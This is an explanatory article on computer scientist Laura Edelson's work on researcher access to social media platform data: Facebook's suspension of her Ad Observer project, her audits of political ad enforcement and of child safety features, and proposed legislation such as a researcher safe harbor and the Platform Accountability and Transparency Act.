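# Laura Edelson on researcher access to platform data and independent audits of platforms

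## Edelson's work and the 2021 dispute with Facebook

Laura Edelson is a computer scientist who teaches at Northeastern University and studies how advertising and misinformation spread on platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. She co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group that she and the computer scientist Damon McCoy ran at New York University (NYU). In August 2021, Facebook suspended both researchers' accounts after a dispute of more than nine months over a tool that collected political advertisements. Edelson has since argued that the law, rather than the companies' goodwill, should determine whether outsiders can examine a platform.

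The underlying problem in the dispute is that platforms hold nearly all the evidence about themselves. Only the company can see every user's feed. Someone who wants to know which voters a campaign tried to reach can use whatever data the company chooses to offer, or independently collect data from what users see. Representative Bill Foster complained about the first option when he opened a September 2021 congressional hearing at which Edelson testified. He said that researchers see only what the companies want them to see and can lose access at any time, according to the official record, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *The Disinformation Black Box* (2022).

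Edelson was a software engineer at Palantir and FactSet before her doctoral and postdoctoral work at NYU, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Laura Edelson*. At NYU she analyzed paid political content on Facebook, Google and Twitter and developed methods for detecting fraudulent actors, according to Northeastern University's *Laura Edelson*. Relations with Facebook were good at first. WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the ‘black box’ of Facebook* reports that in 2018 she and McCoy used the company's new archive of political advertisements to show that Donald Trump, then president, was its biggest political advertiser, and that Facebook welcomed the work as just the kind of use it had hoped for.

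She has also worked for the government twice. The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division hired her as chief technologist during her postdoctoral years, around September 2022, when NYU Tandon reported the appointment in a notice on the Fordham Competition Law Institute's 49th annual conference. She still held the post that December, when she was a keynote speaker at Stanford Law School's *Computational Antitrust* (2022). The law firm Mintz (2024) reported that the department's Civil Rights Division introduced her as its chief technologist in October 2024; the Justice Department described her then as "recently retained." Both jobs had ended by June 2025, when ChinaFile listed them as former positions.

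### How Ad Observer worked

Facebook's archive of political advertisements listed each advertisement's buyer, the dates it ran and the location of the people who saw it, but not the characteristics the advertiser had used to target them. This omission mattered a great deal to Edelson. Facebook did disclose some targeting information to individual users, who could click on an advertisement and open a panel headed "Why am I seeing this ad?" Ad Observer, a browser extension, pooled the information from those panels. It grew out of work that journalists at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, began in 2017, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021).

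Volunteers installed the extension in Chrome or Firefox. The browser warned that the extension could read and change data on Facebook and YouTube, and the extension stayed inactive until the volunteer opened and accepted its terms of use. Volunteers could then enter their age group, gender and ethnicity, or skip that step. As they used Facebook as usual, the extension copied each advertisement's text, image and link, the advertiser's name and disclosure line, the time the advertisement appeared, and Facebook's explanation of the targeting. According to Ad Observer's website, the extension did not record the volunteer's name, Facebook ID number, birthday or friend list, or anything the volunteer did with the advertisement.

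The extension then sent the copy to NYU. If the volunteer had chosen to share a demographic profile, the extension sent that too, along with an identification number for the installation. According to NYU's privacy policy for Ad Observer, the university added the advertisement and any profile to a public database but left out the identification number. Volunteers could view everything the extension had processed on their own machine under a tab called "My Archive."

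By October 2020 the project had about 6,500 volunteers and the targeting data for more than 200,000 advertisements. A year later it had 16,000 volunteers, Edelson told Congress in *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (2021). In her examples, an entry might show that an advertiser had targeted "married men" or people interested in "African-American culture." Because the volunteers had selected themselves, the data they donated were not a random sample of what Facebook's users saw. The data could show that an advertisement had run and how its buyer had targeted it, but not how many people it had reached.

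The team also ran a similarly named website, Ad Observatory, where journalists and the public could search political ads by state and by contest. The site combined data donated by volunteers with data supplied by Facebook, and its dependence on Facebook's data later gave the company leverage.

### From the letter to the suspension

In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (2021), the company's public defense of the suspension, Mike Clark wrote that Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the tool. On October 16, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Allison Hendrix, a privacy policy official at Facebook, formally demanded that the team end the project and delete its data by November 30 or face possible "additional enforcement action." She wrote that scraping tools, "no matter how well-intentioned,"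 broke the company's rules against bulk collection. (Scraping usually means using software to copy data from a website automatically.) The Wall Street Journal revealed the demand in a story that Fox Business carried as *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting*.

Edelson publicly refused a week later. "The public has a right to know how political ads are targeted," she wrote in a post that the Jamaica Observer quoted in *Facebook seeks to block political ad targeting research* (2020). She told the Journal that the team would stop only if Facebook published the information itself. After the Journal's story, Facebook said it would take no action until well after the election.

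Months of negotiation followed. In early 2021 Facebook offered the researchers targeting data on the 2020 election through its Open Research and Transparency (FORT) program. Clark called this a fuller set than the one they had collected, and they turned it down. Whether it was fuller is debatable. According to press reports that three senators later raised with Facebook, the set covered only the three months before the election and omitted advertisements seen by fewer than 100 people. Casey Newton, in *There’s a better way for Facebook to resolve its fight with NYU researchers*, writes that researchers also complained of having to work on a laptop supplied by Facebook, where they could not run their own analysis tools. The data also covered a fixed past period, so it could not replace a tool that was still collecting.

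On the evening of August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and the project's lead engineer. Their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, pointed out that Edelson had told the company hours earlier that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Edelson said Facebook was silencing the team because its work exposed problems on the platform. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, since the deadline in Facebook's letter had passed eight months before.

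When the NYU researchers lost their accounts, they also lost access to two sources of data. The first was the Ad Library API, an interface through which programs could request data from Facebook's advertising archive. Researchers could use it if they signed an agreement limiting how they used and shared the data. The second was CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook marketed mainly to owners of large accounts who wanted to know how well their posts were doing. It covered some public content on Facebook and Instagram, and misinformation researchers had come to depend on it. By Edelson's count, more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the NYU project also lost access. She and McCoy wrote in The Guardian (2021) that month that they had had to suspend their investigations into vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the Capitol riot.

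Ad Observer kept running after the suspension because it worked inside volunteers' browsers and did not depend on the researchers' accounts. The suspension therefore did not stop the data collection that Facebook called a violation, but it did end the team's use of data that Facebook had agreed to provide.

### Privacy and the consent order

Clark argued that the extension scraped data without permission and that its makers had programmed it to evade Facebook's detection systems. He also said it gathered information about Facebook users who had never installed it or agreed to the collection. According to Clark, Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order," a reference to its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

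Facebook had reasons to be nervous about the researchers' browser extension. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data through an academic researcher, and the resulting scandal led the FTC to press the company to control outsiders' access. An October 2020 analysis in the newsletter Stratechery, *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics*, gives the best version of the company's argument. A browser extension can technically read everything on the page, including posts by friends who have not agreed to it. The researchers promised to take only the advertisements, but Facebook had accepted Cambridge Analytica's promises too, and regulators had punished it for being too lax.

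This is a good argument against relying on promises, but it is weaker against Ad Observer, because the team published the code and outsiders could check what it did. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice before recommending it to users. It reported in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that the extension collected ads and their targeting, but no personal posts or information about friends. Edelson also rejected the word "scraping". She said that a scraper operates the browser by itself, whereas the extension recorded only the ads a person was shown while browsing.

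The users who Facebook said had not consented turned out to be advertisers. Facebook had already told a reporter for the technology site Protocol in March 2021 that these users had not consented, and the reporter passed the claim on to Edelson. "If this is true," she answered, "this is my nightmare," according to Protocol's *Platforms vs. PhDs* (2021). The Verge, citing Protocol's reporting, described the data as the names and profile pictures of public pages that ran political advertisements, and the contents of those advertisements. Edelson told the Columbia Journalism Review that the names were, "technically speaking, Facebook user names." She told Congress that they belonged to paying advertisers, such as ExxonMobil or Biden for President, and that Facebook itself treated all its advertisements as public.

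Her reply answers most of the complaint, though perhaps not all of it. Facebook told Newton that private individuals sometimes pay to promote a post, such as a fundraiser, and that the extension would then collect their names and photographs. It added that the tool might collect comments on advertisements, and that the targeting panel could help identify other people who had interacted with them. The claim about comments conflicts with Mozilla's review and with the researchers' own account, in which the extension read nothing outside the frame of the advertisement. The point about individuals is fair, because a person who pays to promote a fundraiser is both an advertiser and a private citizen, though Newton judged any harm to such people extremely minor.

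Within two days, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected the legal claim in a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), Levine wrote that nothing in the order stopped Facebook from making exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest." He noted that the company had by then conceded the point, and hoped it was not using privacy as a pretext. Facebook had also told researchers at Princeton that the FTC settlement dictated the terms of a data contract, then later admitted that no legal mandate existed, according to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*.

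Levine wrote in his letter that Facebook was free to make an exception, not that it had to, and he declined to referee the dispute. In a statement from the Knight First Amendment Institute the same day, Edelson called on Facebook to restore her accounts. On August 6, U.S. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Mark Warner asked Zuckerberg whether the company would now restore access.

Facebook apparently never restored the researchers' accounts. They were still suspended when Edelson testified on September 28, 2021. WHYY reported that she and McCoy were still banned after she moved to Northeastern, and that they were getting their data through a research partner. A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, would not discuss the case. Ad Observer stayed available for Firefox, but its developers last updated that version in November 2022, according to Mozilla's listing.

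### Collecting, receiving and auditing

The dispute involved three separate issues, though people on both sides spoke of "access." Edelson's later positions make little sense if the three are treated as one.

Facebook's letter denied the NYU team permission to collect data. Volunteers were willing to donate the advertisements they saw, and the team needed only for Facebook not to interfere with copying them. A *researcher safe harbor* is a legal shield for researchers who collect platform data themselves under set conditions. In 2018 the Knight Institute had asked Facebook to write a voluntary version into its terms of service, but Facebook did not. Without such protection, even sympathetic institutions avoid involvement. Rebekah Tromble, who directs a research institute at George Washington University and supported the NYU team, told Protocol that the institute could not fund tools that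 relied on scraping.

Some data never appears on any volunteer's screen. CrowdTangle, for example, did not show how many people had seen a given post. Facebook had that number, but no browser extension could have worked it out. Getting such data requires *mandated access*, a legal duty on platforms to give data to researchers or the public. Edelson asked Congress for both a safe harbor and mandated access, conceding that a safe harbor "would not directly give researchers access to data."

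An *external audit* is a test of a platform's claims or systems by people the platform does not control. It requires data, but having data does not by itself amount to an audit. Edelson's team conducted an external audit when it compared political ads donated by its volunteers with the archive Facebook presented as its record of such ads, and found more than 100,000 missing from the archive.

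## Why Edelson says platforms cannot be left to report on themselves

Edelson told Congress in September 2021 that it was time "to acknowledge that voluntary transparency has failed." She argues that platforms choose what they disclose about themselves, that their disclosures have often been incomplete or wrong, and that they can cut off access for people whose findings they dislike. If she is right, a platform's own reports, data tools and announcements cannot establish whether it keeps its promises, and outsiders must be able to check.

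### What the platforms choose to disclose

In 2021 the large platforms disclosed very different amounts of data. Twitter sold access to a small share of public tweets, at a price many university researchers could not afford. TikTok offered researchers nothing. Google had no program for studying public YouTube data, and Edelson considered it the least transparent of the major companies. Facebook shared more, but within limits it set itself. For example, its archive of political advertisements left out ads from organizations Facebook classed as news publishers and posts that advertisers paid influencers to promote.

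Even an accurate figure can mislead when the company chooses which figures to publish. Renée DiResta, then research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, gave British lawmakers an example that October, according to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). If someone creates a huge batch of fake accounts and the platform removes them, its next transparency report shows a jump in removals, and the problem appears to have grown. Readers cannot tell what share of the fake accounts the platform caught.

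Meta responds to this kind of criticism by saying that it discloses more about political advertising than television, radio or any other digital advertising platform, according to WXPR's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021). Edelson's own ranking of the companies partly supports that claim. But Meta still withheld the number that was most needed for her best-known study.

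Edelson and her colleagues studied engagement (visible reactions such as likes, comments and shares) with Facebook posts from American news sources during the 2020 election. Posts from sources that regularly published misinformation got six times as much engagement as posts from sources with a record of accuracy, and the advantage held across the political spectrum. Facebook objected that engagement does not measure reach, the number of people who see a post.

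The objection matters because interaction counts alone don't show how widely Facebook distributed a post. Suppose a post from an unreliable site gets 600 interactions and a post from a reliable one gets 100. Facebook may have shown the first post 60,000 times and the second 10,000 times, with 1% of viewers reacting to each. Or it may have shown both posts 10,000 times, with 6% of viewers reacting to the first and 1% to the second. A mixture of the two is also possible. To distinguish these cases, researchers need impression data, the counts of how many times each post was shown, which CrowdTangle did not include.

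Facebook's objection was therefore correct, and it was also a good argument for releasing the impression data, as Edelson had asked in her testimony. Two weeks later, she was less careful with the finding when she told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, "Misinformation is more engaging than factual content. It just is." Her study compared publishers, though, and an unreliable publisher also prints true stories. The committee's chair then described the result as misinformation spreading six times more effectively, which is a claim about reach rather than engagement, and Edelson did not correct him. She said that Facebook had not disputed the numbers, which was fair, since Facebook had disputed what they meant.

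### Errors in Facebook's political ad records

The clearest evidence that a platform's disclosures were incomplete came from Ad Observer. Edelson's team found 100,000 political ads missing from Facebook's archive. Because Ad Observer's volunteers saw only a small fraction of the ads that ran, this figure is a minimum and not an error rate. Edelson did not tell Congress how many of the missing ads belonged to categories that Facebook left out on purpose.

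Edelson testified that in the weeks before the hearing, The New York Times and Politico had each reported a major error in the data Facebook gave researchers. One was in data sent to people studying misinformation, and the other was in CrowdTangle's data on the January 6 riot. Other academics had found both errors while trying to use the tools to audit the company's claims.

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022; first released in December 2021) reports a much larger test of how well Facebook identified political ads. Facebook relied on advertisers to declare their own political ads and used software, with some human review, to catch undeclared ones. The Ad Library API returned only ads that Facebook already knew to be political, so the researchers collected ads themselves. From July 2020 to February 2021, they copied, about once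 a day, the active ads of pages that had recently run at least one political ad, and checked each ad again 14 days after it first appeared. They collected 33.8 million ads, about 4.2 million of them political, from 215,030 pages.

Facebook had flagged 72,678 of the ads as political ads that their buyers should have declared. Three of the researchers took a random sample of 300 flagged ads from US advertisers and checked them against Facebook's own definition. They judged 55 percent not political and 22 percent political, and could not agree on the rest. Many of the wrongly flagged ads were for ordinary products, and others dealt with COVID-19 or health.

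To count the ads Facebook missed, the team looked only at pages that plainly belonged to politicians, parties and other political organizations, because the policy required those pages to declare every ad. It found 116,963 ads that the pages had not declared and Facebook had not caught within 14 days. Missed ads also disappear from the public archive, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, so outsiders must judge Facebook's enforcement from an incomplete record. The missed ads also weakened Facebook's ban on political ads in the United States after the November 2020 election. During the ban, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

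In an opinion article republished by CEPA, a Washington policy institute, Le Pochat and Edelson put Facebook's error rate at 83 percent. Meta told NPR that the same study suggested "potential issues with less than 5 percent of all political ads." Both figures fit the data. The researchers estimated about 157,000 errors, counting both false alarms and misses. That is equal to 83 percent of the roughly 190,000 undeclared ads that Facebook either flagged or missed, and just under 4 percent of all 4.3 million or so political ads in the study, most of which the advertisers had declared. The higher figure is the better measure of Facebook's enforcement, because the company did nothing to catch the ads that advertisers declared. The lower figure is closer to what a user of the archive would want to know.

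The 83 percent figure has its own weaknesses. It leaves out ads that Facebook blocked before they ran, and the company said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States in the months before the election. It also assumes that the American rate of false alarms holds worldwide. But Le Pochat and colleagues also made two choices that favored Facebook. They counted missed ads only on obviously political pages, where enforcement should have been easiest, and they counted flagged ads they could not agree on as correctly flagged.

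Facebook missed 0.85 percent of the ads from political pages in the United States and as many as 45 percent in Malaysia. Le Pochat and Edelson attribute this gap to underinvestment abroad. They may well be right, but the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rates depend on how often advertisers declared their ads as well as on how well Facebook detected the rest. Facebook caught 3.7 percent of the undeclared ads from American political pages, slightly less than the 4.9 percent it caught worldwide.

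Both lead authors thought Facebook had improved since 2016. "I would say it has gotten somewhat better," Edelson told NPR, according to WXPR. But she said the errors "aren't subtle" and blamed them on a lack of investment.

### Being able to check a company's account

Although the audit was external, its data came from Facebook's own website. The researchers had no reason to think the site was omitting ads, but they had no way to confirm that it returned all of them.

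The 2021 suspension cut the NYU team off from Facebook's data tools, and Edelson told Congress that the company had sent similar threats to other researchers and journalists. If the company under study can withdraw the data, whatever its reasons, researchers cannot rely on having it.

The premises leave open who should do the checking, since a regulator with confidential access could do it without any researcher seeing the data. Edelson addressed this question on October 14, 2021, when she gave evidence on Britain's draft Online Safety Bill, under which platforms would assess their own risks and report to a regulator. Darren Jones, a member of Parliament, said that engineers might explain the system to the compliance team, who would write down the least the law requires, and that the publicity team would then announce that all was well. He asked how anyone could get companies to audit and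 report on their algorithms truthfully.

Edelson, a former software engineer, advised the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill to look at what algorithms do rather than how they work, because a complex algorithm has many parts and one part often counteracts another. An algorithm's effects can also change when nobody has touched the code. Her team saw this in early 2020, when Facebook's handling of ads shifted after COVID-19 became a political subject in the United States. She also pointed out that a platform could report in good faith and still be mistaken. Risk assessments therefore needed to come with data, she said, because nobody could judge their worth without it.

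Edelson asked for transparency about what a platform's policies mean in practice, how much it enforces them, and how accurate the enforcement is. A user who reports a threatening post and gets no response cannot tell whether the post fell below the platform's threshold or a moderator made a mistake. She thought the companies should be checking their own decisions "in an auditing way," and noted that Facebook had started to report on some of this. She did not ask Parliament to require third-party audits during the session.

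Another witness, Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommendation system, said that if regulators force companies to hand over their internal research, the companies have a reason to stop doing it. Edelson proposed releasing public data instead, so that outsiders could reach their own conclusions without depending on the companies' studies. This avoids the problem Chaslot raised, but it doesn't replace what a company can learn from private data. Edelson accepted that some private data could not be made public.

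### Testing the products themselves

Researchers can't check a platform's data without access to it, but they can test a safety feature the platform advertises with little more than a phone and some accounts. Edelson's later work made use of this difference.

In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, with default protections meant to reassure parents. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook director turned whistleblower, tested the safety tools in March 2025 and found problems with most of them. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that he then approached Edelson because of her experience in security. Her research group, Cybersecurity for Democracy, worked with him on a second round of tests in June and July. The results appeared that September in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which Edelson co-wrote.

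The researchers started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements and tested 47 of them. They set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, supervising parents, and adults or other teenagers with bad intentions, and left the teenagers' settings at their defaults. They tried each tool as a teenager using the app normally, as a teenager trying to get around the tool, and as an outsider trying to get past it. They recorded the screen throughout.

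The team rated a tool red if it no longer existed or if someone could defeat it in under three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as described. Thirty tools got red (64 percent), nine yellow (19 percent) and eight green (17 percent). In one test, a message telling the recipient to kill herself went through with no warning or filtering. In March an adult account could message a teenager who did not follow it, but Meta had fixed that by the later tests.

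The research group noted that Meta's list consisted of press releases, some of which described tools the company had since dropped. The 64 percent rated red is therefore the share of announced protections that were gone or ineffective, not the share of Instagram's current tools that fail. It is still a reasonable measure of whether Meta's public account of its product could be trusted, which was Edelson's question.

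Edelson called the matter "a pretty classic consumer protection issue." She told Hendrix that parents want to know whether a tool Meta has described exists and works. Researchers can answer that question without deciding which posts Instagram should remove. She thought researchers had a responsibility to verify platforms' claims about their products because platforms had misrepresented those products so often.

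The report compared its method to crash-testing a car. Béjar described Instagram as a car with about 50 airbags, where the ones around the driver fail to go off. When Meta announced further teen protections in October 2025, Edelson compared the company to a carmaker that adds a new crumple zone without saying whether it has fixed the airbags. A crash test can show that an airbag fails, but not how many crashes there will be. Likewise, the report did not estimate how often teenagers came to harm, and it suggested large surveys of users for that purpose.

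Meta rejected the report, saying it misrepresented how the tools worked. The campaign groups Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS were partners in the report and used its findings to press for the Kids Online Safety Act in the United States and a stronger Online Safety Act in Britain. Cybersecurity for Democracy stated in the report that it had not helped to write the section on legislation and that its policy was not to endorse any legislation. The campaigners' aims are a good reason to read their commentary warily, but they matter less for the individual tests, which anyone with a few accounts could try to repeat.

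### The four-platform study of 2026

A larger study, "Broken, Buried, or Missing", followed on June 29, 2026, from the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of NYU and Northeastern. Edelson led the research, and her co-authors included Lexie Matsumoto, an NYU graduate student. The campaign group Heat Initiative supported the study, as it had the Instagram report, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The researchers described their work as the first independent audit of advertised child safety tools on four major platforms, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*.

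Between December 2025 and June 2026, they tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, again with accounts posing as children and adults. To pass, a feature had to do what the company claimed, and a child had to realistically be able to find and use it. Thirty-five features passed. Of the 51 that failed, nine were "missing," meaning that the researchers could not trigger them; 34 were "broken," of which 12 were also too hard to find; and eight worked but were too hard to find in the settings, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Snapchat had the highest failure rate at 73 percent, followed by Instagram at 66, YouTube at 55 and TikTok at 50, Duffy reported for CNN in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*.

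After a teen account on TikTok searched for material on eating disorders and self-harm, the app suggested "how to pretend to eat your food." On Snapchat, an adult account could find and message a child's account. None of the anti-bullying tools worked on any platform. Two simpler measures did work. Instagram makes new teen accounts private, and TikTok gives children under 13 a version with no search or messaging. Edelson's main lesson was that platforms should make the safest setting the default or, for the youngest users, remove the risky service.

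The companies disputed much of this, and some of their objections are reasonable. Researchers had classed Instagram's "pause to rethink" prompt as missing after it failed to appear on a bullying comment. Meta told CNN that the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. It also suggested that the researchers never saw warning screens for sensitive posts because no sensitive posts had come up. A few test accounts can easily fail to meet a condition that the company has not made clear, and calling a feature "missing" in that case overstates the finding. YouTube and Meta also pointed to parental controls, which the study did not cover.

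Other objections were about what counts as a failure. Instagram blocks an adult from starting a conversation with a teenager who doesn't follow them, but if the teenager writes first, the adult can reply freely. The researchers considered the protection compromised, while Meta considered it to be working as intended because the teenager had chosen to make contact. This distinction is easy to miss. Engadget had to correct its article *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* because it implied that an Instagram feature had failed when the study had found it working as intended.

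Snap complained that the researchers had deliberately bypassed its safeguards and so did not behave like typical users. That is true of some of the tests, but a safeguard against predatory adults has to withstand people who are trying to get past it. TikTok replied that its "internal review" had confirmed that the features worked, and Meta said that teenagers were seeing less sensitive content and getting less unwanted contact. Both companies were again reporting on themselves. Meta's claim could be true alongside the study's findings, because neither report measured how often teenagers encountered harm.

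The best support for the study came from journalists at The New York Times, who repeated the tests and reproduced many of the findings, according to the newspaper's story, carried by The Star as *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026). The Snapchat problems remained nearly a month after the researchers reported them to the company. TikTok had removed the harmful search suggestions, but a reporter's teen account still filled with images promoting extreme weight loss after a few searches about dieting.

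### The kind of audit Edelson has called for

In their opinion article, Le Pochat and Edelson argued that the law should guarantee access to platform data for academics, civil society groups, journalists and the general public, so that all of them could examine how platforms enforce their rules. Edelson's public statements don't amount to a demand that the law also force platforms to undergo audits by outside firms.

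The most precise statement on product testing is in a note that Cybersecurity for Democracy contributed to the 2025 Instagram report. The group wrote that independent scenario testing "should become a standard practice" and that regulators and civil society should do it as well as researchers. It compared this with the independent testing of most other safety features in society. It did not propose a statute, name a body to certify the testers or say who should pay them.

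## Safe harbors, public data and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

Anyone with a phone and a few accounts can test an advertised safety feature, but most of Edelson's research needs data that platforms hold or forbid outsiders to collect. In her September 2021 testimony, Edelson asked Congress for three laws. The first would make the largest advertising platforms publish every ad they run in machine-readable form. The second would create a safe harbor for researchers who collect platform data themselves. The third would give researchers and journalists access to public posts that had meaningful reach or came from public figures with meaningful audiences.

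Facebook's archive covered only ads about politics, elections and social issues. Edelson wanted all ads disclosed, because ads can be harmful without being political. She cited Facebook ads that used misleading claims to steer conservative retirees into trading their retirement funds for precious metals. She had first called for universal disclosure in 2020 with nearly a dozen other researchers, and in December 2021 she and four co-authors published a proposed standard for it.

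The laws on ads and public posts would require platforms to provide data, but the safe harbor would not, as Edelson told Congress. It would settle the legality of work that "currently exists in limbo," letting researchers collect their own samples and compare them with the data platforms provide. Edelson's team found the gaps in Facebook's ad archive this way.

### How a safe harbor would work

The legal uncertainty comes from contract law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Facebook's terms of service ban both automated data collection without the company's permission and accounts created only for research. The Act, a federal law, imposes civil and criminal liability for accessing a computer "without authorization." In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them. It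 left open whether a website's written terms can put an area off limits, or whether only a technical barrier can. Researchers who broke Facebook's terms therefore could not be sure they were safe from prosecution.

In *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University drafted a bill to remove both risks. The institute's lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy in their dispute with Facebook, so it was not a neutral party. Edelson gave feedback on the proposal, but the institute did not ask her or the other commenters to endorse it.

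Anyone, with or without professional credentials, could rely on the bill's protection if their project was meant to inform the public about matters of public concern and nobody used the data for anything else. The institute did not want platforms or the government to decide who counts as a journalist.

The bill covers automated collection, data that users donate (including through a browser extension), and research accounts that imitate different kinds of users. Researchers could collect publicly available information, even if a visitor must log in to see it, along with ads and the platform's explanations of how advertisers targeted them. The FTC could add categories that did not unduly burden privacy. In return, researchers would have to secure the data and could not publish anything that readily identified a user without that user's consent, unless the user was a public official or public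 figure. They could not pass the data to a government body or materially burden the platform's operation, and they would have to take reasonable steps to avoid misleading users with their research accounts.

A project that met these conditions would be immune from civil and criminal liability for collecting the data. A platform could still sue, but it would lose if the researchers showed the court that they had complied. It could also keep putting up technical barriers, though the law would protect researchers who got around them.

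The draft closely fits Ad Observer because it covers browser extensions and lists almost exactly the information that Ad Observer copied. If the bill had been law in October 2020, Facebook's demand that the team shut the project down would have had little legal force. The team might have had to make one change, because the privacy rules could have required it to keep the names of private individuals who paid to promote a post out of its public database.

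However, the safe harbor would not have protected the researchers' accounts, because it blocks lawsuits and prosecutions but not suspensions. When senators put a version of it into their own bill, a summary from Senator Chris Coons's office stated that platforms could still shut down accounts in response to scraping. Edelson's team would still have lost access to CrowdTangle and the Ad Library API, and only a law giving researchers a right to data could have prevented that.

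### The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act

In December 2021, Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar published a draft of PATA. It covered the subjects of all three of Edelson's requests and added a way for researchers to get nonpublic data.

Under the draft, a university researcher would submit a project to the National Science Foundation (NSF). If the NSF approved the project, it would specify the data the platform had to provide and send the application to a new office in the FTC. That office would set the privacy and security rules. It could require encryption, remove identifying details or make researchers work in a secure room. The platform could comment before the rules became final. Before publishing, the researchers would have to show their work to the platform and the FTC so both could check it for personal information and trade secrets. The platform could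 object, but the FTC office would decide, and either side could appeal to a federal court.

Under the draft, the FTC would also have to require regular disclosures about ads, widely shared content, moderation decisions and algorithms. Its safe harbor was nearly identical to the Knight Institute's.

A platform that refused to comply would face a court order and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company of Facebook's size unless the violations are numerous. The more serious threat was losing the protection of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. A platform would lose that shield in a particular case if the FTC found that it had withheld required data and the failure had significantly contributed to the harm alleged.

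Edelson called the draft "truly comprehensive" and said it would give researchers "a real pathway" to understanding online harms and starting to find solutions, according to NYU Tandon's *US Senators announce new social media legislation*.

Senators formally introduced the bill in Congress in late 2022 and again in 2023. They seem to have dropped the threat to Section 230 by 2023, since it does not appear in the summary that Coons's office issued for that year's bill, *The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. Coons and Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the current version, S. 3292, on December 1, 2025, according to Congress's record of the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025).

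S. 3292 would apply to platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, up from 25 million in the 2021 draft. Researchers at nonprofit organizations could apply as well as those at universities, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. Researchers could not get private messages, biometric data or precise locations, and nobody could challenge approval decisions in court. Platforms would have to keep a public library of all ads, showing who paid for each one, how the buyer targeted it and how many people it reached. That would supply the targeting data that Ad Observer was built to collect. Platforms would also have to publish posts that at least 10,000 people had seen or that came from accounts with at least 25,000 followers.

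The bill has not advanced. A third senator, David McCormick, signed on in January 2026, but PolicyRisk lists no votes. PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a page from another bill-tracking service, still lists the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Edelson therefore endorsed a version of the bill that senators have since changed in several ways. The sponsors' announcement of the current bill, *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), quotes ten supporters, but she is not among them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which had just published a report she co-wrote on public data, endorsed the current bill.

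### Public data after CrowdTangle

In 2021, Edelson thought platforms could quickly open public posts to researchers. Facebook could do this by letting more of them use CrowdTangle, and Google by giving them more access to public YouTube data. But by then Facebook had already broken up the team that developed CrowdTangle, after journalists used the tool for critical coverage. Nick Clegg, a top Facebook executive, had complained that "our own tools" were helping journalists "consolidate the wrong narrative," according to the Knight Institute.

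In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that was widely available to journalists and civil society groups. Some of them found it harder to get access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. X had ended free access to its API the year before, and Reddit had tightened its limits. In a 2024 survey of more than 100 researchers, over half said they had abandoned projects because they could not get data. These figures come from *Better Access* (Abdo, Holan and colleagues, 2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report whose 20 authors included Edelson and Brandon Silverman, the founder of CrowdTangle.

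The closure changed what researchers could reasonably ask for, because Edelson's 2021 suggestion relied on a tool that Facebook already ran and could withdraw. *Better Access* instead sets out a minimum that every large platform should provide. This minimum covers "high-influence public data", meaning posts and accounts that matter because of their reach, their source or the way platforms promote them. The paper divides this data into four categories and calls for platforms to supply the most important data in each automatically.

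| Type of data | What platforms should supply automatically | What researchers should also be able to request or collect |
|---|---|---|
| Widely seen content | Posts with more than 10,000 views or 1,000 engagements | The top 2 percent by weekly reach or engagement in a country or language |
| Government and political accounts | National officials, candidates and institutions, and parties with at least 5 percent of seats | Regional and local officials, and smaller parties |
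| Notable public accounts | Accounts with more than 25,000 followers, plus news organizations and journalists | The top 2 percent by weekly reach or engagement |
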